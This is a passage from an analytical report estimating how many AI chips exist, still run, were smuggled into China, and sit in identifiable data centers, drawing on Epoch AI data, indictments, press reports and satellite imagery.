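A chip that leaves a known data center has therefore often changed owners instead of leaving service. Sales totals based on Nvidia's revenue are unaffected, because Nvidia earns nothing from the resale. Lists of data centers can count the chip twice, since an analyst may add it at its new site without removing it from the old one. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that this error was small, because if chips stayed with their first owner for three years while the total grew 2.3-fold a year, resold chips could make up at most about one-twelfth of the total. The share could be far higher among A100s alone, because nearly all of them are old enough to have been resold.

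### How many sold chips still run

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed 7% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it described a stock of only about 4 million H100e, but its method is still useful. Epoch AI assumed that lifespans follow a bell curve with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and also tested averages of three and nine years.

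The table applies the five-year and three-year curves to invented sales figures, in millions of H100e, to estimate how much would still be running at the end of 2026. It assumes that companies sold 30 million H100e in 2026, that sales had grown 2.5-fold every year, and that each year's chips went into service in the middle of that year. These assumptions give total sales of 19.8 million H100e by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million.

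| Year sold | Sold | Still running, five-year average | Still running, three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.31 | 0.11 (37%) | 0.01 (5%) |
| 2022 | 0.77 | 0.48 (63%) | 0.12 (16%) |
| 2023 | 1.92 | 1.62 (84%) | 0.71 (37%) |
| 2024 | 4.80 | 4.57 (95%) | 3.03 (63%) |
| 2025 | 12.00 | 11.88 (99%) | 10.10 (84%) |
| 2026 | 30.00 | 29.96 (almost 100%) | 28.57 (95%) |
| Total | 49.80 | 48.62 (98%) | 42.54 (85%) |

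Cutting the average life from five years to three lowers the total by only about an eighth, because 60% of the computing power is less than a year old. If sales had been the same every year, 80% of the computing power sold would still be running on the five-year curve and 50% on the three-year curve. Growth was probably faster before 2024, since Epoch AI describes a surge in 2023, so the oldest chips should contribute even less to the total than the table suggests.

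Nvidia's data-center chips show the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that the A100's generation provided 87% of their computing power at the end of 2022 but only 21% two years later. The share fell mainly because Hopper's computing power grew from almost nothing to more than three times that of the A100's generation. Hardly any of the fall came from chips going out of service, since the older generation's computing power rose by about a tenth over those two years.

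The three-year curve looks too pessimistic for newer chips. It implies that 16% of them have failed after 18 months, about what Meta's failure rate would give if every failure had permanently destroyed a GPU. The curve is more plausible for chips four or five years old, which may have run hot for most of their lives and which owners have more reason to replace. Both curves cover only failures, so an analyst would still have to subtract working chips that owners had retired.

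The choice of curve affects estimates for older models far more than it affects the total. If all of Nvidia's $11.3 billion of compute revenue in fiscal 2023 (roughly 2022) came from A100s at $12,500 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, Nvidia sold about 900,000. Under the five-year curve, about 570,000 of them would still be running at the end of 2026, compared with about 143,000 under the three-year curve. For the 2.67 million H100s and H200s sold in fiscal 2025, the two figures would be 2.54 million and 1.68 million.

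Suppose investigators had matched 200,000 of those A100s to known buildings. They would still have 370,000 to find on the five-year curve. On the three-year curve, they would already have found 57,000 more than should still be working, which would mean that the curve was wrong, some matched chips no longer worked, or they had counted some twice.

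## Estimating the chips that were smuggled

Sales, customs and repair records are least useful for smuggled chips, because smugglers try to keep those chips out of them. Analysts have to estimate the number from court cases and press reports instead. The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100e had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate covers only chips physically smuggled into China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

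Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal supply chain, and someone in China has to sell them to their final users, so analysts can estimate the number smuggled from either the diversions or the sales. One of Epoch's two methods adds up alleged diversions and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

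### Adding up the known cases

For the first route, Epoch AI listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold by Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten other cases | about 28,000 | about 28,000 |
| Epoch's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows don't sum exactly to the total because the entries are rounded. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power, and most of the allegations are unproven.

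The list leaves out attempts known to have failed, which is sensible because a case's headline value often includes them. Hao Global, a Texas company, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100s and H200s, but prosecutors think only about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch lists 1,776 chips for the case, or $28,000 each. At that price, $160.8 million would have bought about 5,700 chips. The company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case (KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025)).

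The calculation that follows is:

*chips smuggled = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected*

For the middle term, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then takes off roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. With the midpoint of each range, the sum is:

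*(141,000 × 75%) + (111,000 × 50%) + 28,000 = about 190,000*

*190,000 × 80% = 152,000 H100e*

So a little over half of the alleged 282,000 H100e is left before any scaling up.

### The detection rate

Nobody knows what share of smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can work back through old transactions. That seems reasonable, but it is still an analogy, and the answer depends heavily on it:

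| Share detected | Total implied by 152,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 million |
| 25% | 608,000 |
| 60% | 253,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's own figure for this route is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

It is unclear which detection rates the model used. The main text gives a 90% range of 10–80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. If the rate follows a lognormal curve, the kind the model uses for the number of sellers, its median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

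*√(10 × 60) = 24.5*

*√(10 × 80) = 28.3*

The stated median therefore matches the footnote's range, but the published result fits the wider 10–80% range better. Dividing 152,000 by the wider range's median of 28.3% gives 537,000, while dividing it by the footnote range's median of 24.5% gives 620,000. The low end of 180,000 is also easier to reach if detection could be as high as 80%. Most likely, the model used 10–80% and one of the descriptions is out of date, though heavier discounts on the big cases could produce the same result. The discrepancy changes the median estimate by about 80,000 H100e, which is small compared with the overall uncertainty.

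A bigger problem is that each new case raises the estimate if the detection rate stays fixed. In August 2026, after Epoch had finished its count, Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people over the resale of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. At least one defendant denies the charges. Customs held up the last 56 servers. If the other 74 reached China with eight chips each, they carried about 600 chips, or roughly 1,500 H100e. At a fixed 25% detection rate, adding those 1,500 to the list would raise the estimate by 6,000 H100e. But the charges mostly mean that the authorities had found a larger share of the chips already in China, so the detection rate ought to rise as cases accumulate.

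Because the rate is fixed, each large discovery raises the estimate sharply. Supermicro alone accounts for about 340,000 of the 608,000 H100e. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the same calculation gives only about 90,000.

### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026, the Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Supermicro is not a defendant.

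Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, posed as the user of servers that were really for buyers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of these servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice gives a value for the servers that went to China in only one period, saying that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

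The count depends heavily on which of those sums is used. At the average price implied by Epoch's entry, about $31,000 per chip, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 80,000. The indictment alleges that "most" of the servers went to China, which is why Epoch AI starts its range at half. If only the $510 million worth had arrived, the estimate of 608,000 H100e would fall to about 360,000. But Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the indictment describes the $2.5 billion as "at least approximately" the value of the sales, so purchases could have been higher.

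Some outside evidence supports "most". Erich Grunewald, co-author of an earlier smuggling estimate, points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm whose servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. His figure is plausible, since the watts-per-chip figures used earlier for CoreWeave give about 140 megawatts for 80,000 chips, half of them Blackwells. A power requirement that large makes it unlikely that all the servers were running in Thailand, but doesn't show that they went to China.

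Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but no court has ruled on how many chips arrived.

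### Counting sellers in China

The second way to estimate the number of smuggled chips relies on reporters who looked for sellers. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

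From such reports, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find. A rough version for 2024, with the middle of each range on a ratio scale, is:

*75 sellers × 1,565 chips ÷ 82% = about 143,000 chips*

The full model gives a higher estimate because a few very large sellers raise the average. One of them, which the *Financial Times* called Gate of the Era, reportedly sold about $400 million worth of chips in the roughly three months of 2025 when the United States had banned the H20. The top of the range for a seller's volume is nearly 60 times the bottom, so this method is even less precise than the first. Sellers might also exaggerate, or buy from each other, in which case the same chip would be counted twice.

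The result for both years is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### One estimate from two routes

In each simulated outcome, the model takes a weighted average of a diversion figure and a resale figure, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000 despite that weighting. Epoch AI explains that both sets of results have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them raises the median.

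Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, as it would for independent measurements, but these are only partly independent. Five cases are on both lists, though they add up to only about 9,300 chips. Much of the evidence for both estimates comes from the same few newspapers. Supermicro servers also appear throughout the *Financial Times* report that helped set the sellers' volumes for 2025, and nobody outside the investigation can say how many of them were the ones in the indictment. If the reporters and prosecutors all saw the same large operation and missed the same hidden ones, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

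A more cautious way to combine the two routes is to pick one at random for each outcome. With equal weights, that would put the median at around 600,000 H100e and the range at roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. Even the published range is hard to reconcile with Epoch's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to be higher than 300,000, since the model gives at least a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

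### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Its model covered shell companies that bought small lots from resellers and front cloud companies that bought large lots from server makers and passed some of them on. Separately, the paper counted 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

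The newsletter ChinaTalk added 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 312,000 H100e for that year and 452,000 for the two years together. The table shows how Epoch AI compares the three, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
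| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The totals for both years are not the sums of the yearly figures, because the median of a sum generally isn't the sum of the medians. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but about a third of them were A100s, which are much slower. With the 103,000 H100e from the table, the total would be about 415,000.

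Epoch's estimate of smuggled compute in 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's. A little over half of the gap comes from Epoch's higher chip count, and the rest comes from the mix of chips, which averages 1.7 H100e per chip in Epoch's estimate and 1.4 in ChinaTalk's. The estimates therefore differ less in chip counts than in H100e, and the chip count is what matters for finding physical chips.

The three estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took its 2024 seller counts and most of its volumes per seller from CNAS. ChinaTalk and Epoch also both use the *Financial Times* report and the Supermicro charges. News of the charges alone led ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

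ChinaTalk has one check from outside this family. A colleague independently estimated China's total computing power from what its AI models would need, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips make up only 16% of that total, so halving them would lower it to 2.6 million, a change far too small for this kind of check to detect.

### Nvidia's view

Nvidia has long maintained that there is little smuggling to estimate. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion". On 1 December, Huang told legislators under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to the committee summary quoted in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*.

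Two days later he told a Senate committee in writing that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Republic World's *'Don't Believe Megaspeed Was Diverting Chips to China'* treats this as a contradiction, but it may not be one, because the statement is about what Nvidia believed when it made the sales, not where the chips went.

Lawmakers accused Huang of "willful blindness". Two senators had already noted that Singapore's server-fraud charges came before his "no evidence" remark. The Business Times reports that he said he did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, weeks after he claimed the company had "counted every one".

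If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the simplified diversion estimate drops from 608,000 to about 430,000 H100e. Grunewald notes that Nvidia hasn't published how many it found on its later visits.

Whether the total is "insignificant" depends on the baseline. Epoch's median estimate is about 5% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, but about a third of all the computing power in China, which is the baseline that matters for export controls.

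### A country, and almost never a building

These estimates place the chips in China but don't show where in the country they are. In most of the diversion cases, the chips can be traced only as far as a company in Southeast Asia, and the resale evidence identifies sellers, who are rarely the users. The totals also don't show how many of the chips still work.

Smuggling estimates help account for the chips that have no named owner. By the rough figures used earlier, these included Nvidia chips equivalent to about 3.4 million H100s at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of them at Epoch's median estimate, and between 9% and 47% across its range. Ordinary sales records would place many of the smuggled chips in the wrong country. For example, a build record joined to a delivery list would show the Supermicro servers at Company-1, in Southeast Asia.

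Reports occasionally name the companies said to have the servers. Tom's Hardware writes that the Supermicro servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings describe banned Nvidia servers that the AI developer Moonshot rents in China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Prosecutors may have the best list of addresses. The Department of Justice says the defendants' messages discussed where in China the servers were to go, but it has not published the locations.

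## Comparing the records with known data centers

Analysts can use sales and customs records to trace chips toward their destinations. They can also find data centers, estimate how many chips each one holds, and compare the sum with total sales. They don't need the owners' cooperation to do this, because anyone can buy satellite pictures of the buildings.

Epoch AI runs the main public project of this kind. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 of the largest American sites in November 2025, and the list has since grown to 99. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

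### From rooftop fans to chips

Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases. A *New York Times* article led them to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. They then check satellite images for three features that warehouses and factories rarely have together: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

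Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and put the roofs on. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less show individual cooling fans. These matter because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment a building can run:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

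IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies.

The images show seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the towers. A permit for the building gives a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch assumes that a whole Google facility needs 1.2 times its IT power, so the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

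Permits can also provide a separate estimate of a data center's power use. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the generators and their capacity. Some applications include blueprints and the owner's name. But the largest AI sites increasingly install backup generators that cover much less than the power they use, so adding up the generators' capacity gives too low an estimate.

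The last step, as in the CoreWeave estimate, is to divide the IT power by the watts per chip. The result depends on which chip is inside:

| Chip assumed | Watts per chip | Chips in 100 megawatts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,472 | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 2,080 | 48,000 | 120,000 |
| Google's seventh-generation TPU | about 1,700 | 59,000 | 135,000 |

Satellite images don't show which chips are in the racks. Sometimes the company has said which chips it uses, but in most cases Epoch infers the chip model from its own estimates of what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Those estimates come from the sales data, so a site's chip count can't serve as an independent check on them, but its power figure can. If a company's estimated stock of chips needed 5 gigawatts and its buildings could supply only 3, at least one of three things would be wrong: the sales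 estimate, the list of buildings or the assumption that the chips were running.

### How accurate are the site estimates?

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. In practice, the model's predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but this range makes it look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch adjusted the model after seeing some of the reference data. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

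Misreading the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building that size. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes such mistakes harder for outsiders to catch.

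Having several sources for one site helps. Epoch has six sources for the total power of each building at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Their figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

The chip count at Abilene is less certain. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100e. It now estimates 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100e. The extra 234 megawatts would power Blackwell chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, but Epoch has added 509,000. Either the new halls contain more efficient chips, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, or Epoch has raised its estimate for the old halls.

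### How much of the world's stock the sites cover

Earlier site lists relied mostly on press reports and company statements. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that their dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Epoch's list of data centers now covers considerably more:

| Date | Share of the world's AI computing power |
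|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 26% |
| 16 September 2026 | 44% |
| 6 November 2026 | 45% (90% interval: 30–78%) |

Epoch AI's first figure is 5.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) out of 20.2 million. The September figure, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, covers 86 sites. The latest list has 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the five largest alone hold about 4.9 million H100e.

If the 45% estimate is right, more than half of the computing power is in buildings that aren't on the list. The interval around that estimate runs from 22% to 70%. Old chips are probably the worst covered. With some exceptions, Epoch includes only data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, so an A100 that has been in the same rack since 2021 is unlikely to be at a listed site.

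Most of the sites are in the United States, though Epoch accepts smaller ones abroad to balance the list. The list includes sites in Malaysia, and Epoch has also studied a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimates Horinger's capacity at about 100,000 H100e, or 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest site on the list. American officials can photograph Huawei's buildings even though they can't demand its sales records.

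### A test against Amazon's own figure

Amazon's announcement of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is a rare chance to compare site evidence with a known total. Epoch's first estimate, 2.5 million, was far too high. Its current notes contain a more careful calculation from the two campuses built for Anthropic:

| Step | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle, Indiana | 714,000 | 500,000 to 1 million |
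| Chips at Madison, Mississippi | 320,000 | 190,000 to 540,000 |
| The two campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | not given | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | not given | 60–90% |
| All Trainium2s | 1.9 million | 1.3 to 2.7 million |

Amazon's figure falls just inside the final range. The central counts give 1.4 million only if the two campuses hold 74% of all Trainium2s, close to the 76.5% maximum obtained by multiplying the highest shares in the table. The test also wasn't blind, because Epoch AI presents this calculation alongside Amazon's figure, and the range for New Carlisle relies partly on Amazon's statements about that site.

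As with Epoch's first estimate, the weak point is the number of chips outside the two campuses. The weak point in Epoch's 45% coverage figure is the total, which comes from sales data. An error in that total would change the coverage figure even if every building estimate were correct.

### Harmless reasons for a gap

Anyone comparing the number of chips made, rather than sold, with the number at known sites would first have to subtract the chipmaker's own stock. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025 equaled about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. That comparison understates the stock, because the inventory is valued at cost, while Nvidia sells at a gross margin of about 75%. The finished goods in that inventory, valued at $8.8 billion, would have sold for about $35 billion. That would equal roughly 900,000 chips if they were all Blackwells, but the finished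 goods also included networking equipment and gaming cards.

After the sale, the chips may spend weeks at a server maker, and installation takes even longer. In May 2025, CoreWeave told investors that about three months passed between receiving its hardware and earning money from it.

These delays hide a surprising number of chips because the stock is growing so fast. If it triples every year, as it did in 2025, and every chip takes the same time to start running, then:

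*share of chips not yet running = 1 − (1/3)^(delay in years)*

With a one-month delay, 9% of all the computing power ever sold would not be running yet. The share would be 24% with a three-month delay and 42% with a six-month delay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gets similar results from its sales data. Assuming a one-quarter delay, it estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation, out of 20 million sold by the end of 2025. A two-quarter delay would lower that estimate to about 12 million.

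### Are many chips sitting unused?

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that his problem was now a lack of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than a shortage of chips, and that chips could end up sitting in inventory. Skeptics of the AI boom took this as a sign that companies were buying chips they couldn't use. The dispute mixes two claims, that installed chips are underused and that delivered chips have not yet been installed.

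The evidence against the first claim is fairly strong. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data center. CoreWeave's revenue is also consistent with heavy use of its chips. If the chips Epoch estimates it had were rented out 80% of the time, at $2 an hour for Hoppers and $3 for Blackwells, they would have brought in $4.93 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion. This check depends on the assumed prices, so it can't distinguish 80% use from, say, 75%. Some idle time is normal. Large AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, partly because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI.

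The second claim could still be true. If millions of chips were waiting for power, the ones already running would be scarcer and cost more to rent, and rental prices did rise.

The best evidence that chips don't wait long is the cost of leaving them unused. A company that buys 100,000 chips at $35,000 each and stores them for three months has $3.5 billion tied up in chips that earn nothing. That is why Epoch's estimate for CoreWeave has the delay shrinking during 2025. CoreWeave said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks of receiving access to the requisite data center infrastructure", but that period starts when the building is ready, so it leaves out any time the chips had already waited. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says its hyperscale partners brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, twice as fast as the previous generation. Nvidia has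 an interest in saying so, and early shipments to its best-prepared customers may not be typical.

The low coverage of the site lists is poor evidence that chips are being hoarded in storage. In March 2026, Epoch's list was missing about 15 million H100e. Its coverage then rose from 26% to 44% in less than six months as Epoch added sites. Some of that computing power was new, but much of the gap probably came from buildings that Epoch had not yet added.

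Nadella's remark and the installation delays make it likely that several million H100e were idle at the end of 2025, most of them for only a few months. The number idle for longer is unclear because there is no public count of chips in storage.

### A ledger for Nvidia's chips

Epoch's ownership data run through the end of 2025, so a full ledger of Nvidia's chips can't extend past that date. The coverage figure for 31 March 2026 has a denominator of 20.2 million H100e, almost exactly what all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The ledger can therefore be used to trace chips sold by December to the buildings where they were running in March.

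The entries are in H100e because the ownership and site data use that unit. The ranges in the last three columns assume that the sales figure is right.

| | Sold | Owner named | Country known | Building known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million H100e | 13 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Range | 11–15 | 8.7–10.0 | 2.7–6.3 | 2.3–5.9 |
| Share of chips sold | 100% | 72% | 29% | 26% |
| Source | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's revenue | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's remarks, analysts and filings | Known buildings, plus official sales to China | Epoch AI, from images, permits and company statements |
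| Rests on owners' own statements? | No | Partly: CoreWeave, xAI, Tesla and capital spending | Partly, through the buildings | Partly: xAI's sites and some others |

The estimate of 13 million H100e sold is the rough figure used earlier. Its range is about 15% either way, similar to Epoch's interval for one quarter of Hopper sales. Nvidia's own totals support the estimate. The 7 million chips it had shipped through October 2025 equal 11.5 million H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.5, and two more months of sales would add about 2 million. Epoch's notes put xAI's 550,000 H100e at about 3% of Nvidia's sales, which would make the total 18 million. The 3% is probably a mistake, because it fits the combined sales of all chipmakers.

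The figure of 9.3 million for chips with a named owner is the sum of the earlier figures for the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla. The range comes from taking the hyperscalers' share as 55–65% instead of exactly 60%.

**Country known.** This column includes only chips at known sites and the 400,000 H100e that Chinese customers bought through official channels, because an owner's nationality doesn't establish where its chips are. Estimates from customs statistics divide nearly the whole stock among countries, but they don't show which country any particular chip is in.

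**Building known.** The central figure is 26% of Nvidia's 13 million. That percentage is the coverage for all chipmakers, and Nvidia's true share could be somewhat different. Of the 5.2 million H100e at listed sites, about 0.7 million were Trainium2s at Amazon's two campuses and others were Google's TPUs, so Nvidia's part can't have been much above 4.5 million on that list. The top of the range is based on the November coverage of 45%, to allow for sites that Epoch has added since. The bottom is a third below the central figure, the same proportion as the lower end of Epoch's interval for November.

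### Who has the chips that nobody has placed

Subtracting 3.4 million from 13 million leaves 9.6 million H100e with no known building. If nearly all the chips at known sites belong to the named owners, the remainder divides roughly like this:

| Probable holder | Million H100e without a known building |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla | 5.9 |
| Chinese customers who bought officially | 0.4 |
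| Holders of chips smuggled into China | 0.7 (0.3–1.6) |
| Smaller neoclouds, sovereign AI projects, other companies and universities | 2.6 (1.7–3.0) |

More than half of the unplaced chips therefore belong to well-known companies. Microsoft, for instance, could show where many of them are by publishing its chip count for each site. This would require the owners' cooperation, but these companies have less reason to hide their chips than smugglers do.

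Every row includes some chips that were not running. If chips took two quarters to come online after delivery, about 2.6 million of the 9.6 million H100e were still in crates or unfinished data centers in March 2026. Failed chips would account for a few percent at most.

Subtracting figures in the table can't reveal smuggling, because an error of 2 million H100e in Nvidia's sales is well within the ledger's range and is about three times the median estimate for smuggled chips.

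### How large a cluster can stay unseen

Epoch says that many data centers below 100 megawatts are probably missing from its list. A site just under that size could hold 68,000 H100s or 48,000 Blackwells. All 3.3 million H100e in the last two rows of the table would fit into about 28 such sites if the chips were Blackwells, or 49 if they were H100s. The list includes some sites below 100 megawatts, but one just under that size with no press coverage and no online permit could easily go unnoticed.

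Some larger clusters are hard to measure even when analysts know the building. Amazon's standard data centers can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but they have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch's model doesn't work on them. In a building where many companies rent space, analysts can get the total power from images but can't tell whose servers use it or whether those servers contain AI chips.

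Export rules apply to far smaller clusters than satellites can pick out. The limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access is equivalent to about 758 H100s, which need 1.1 megawatts. That is roughly a hundredth of the size at which Epoch expects to start missing sites, and a cluster that size could occupy one room in an ordinary data center. Even the 50,000 or so chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centers would need only 74 megawatts if they were H100s, or 104 if they were Blackwells. If they were split among three buildings, they would probably not appear on any public list.
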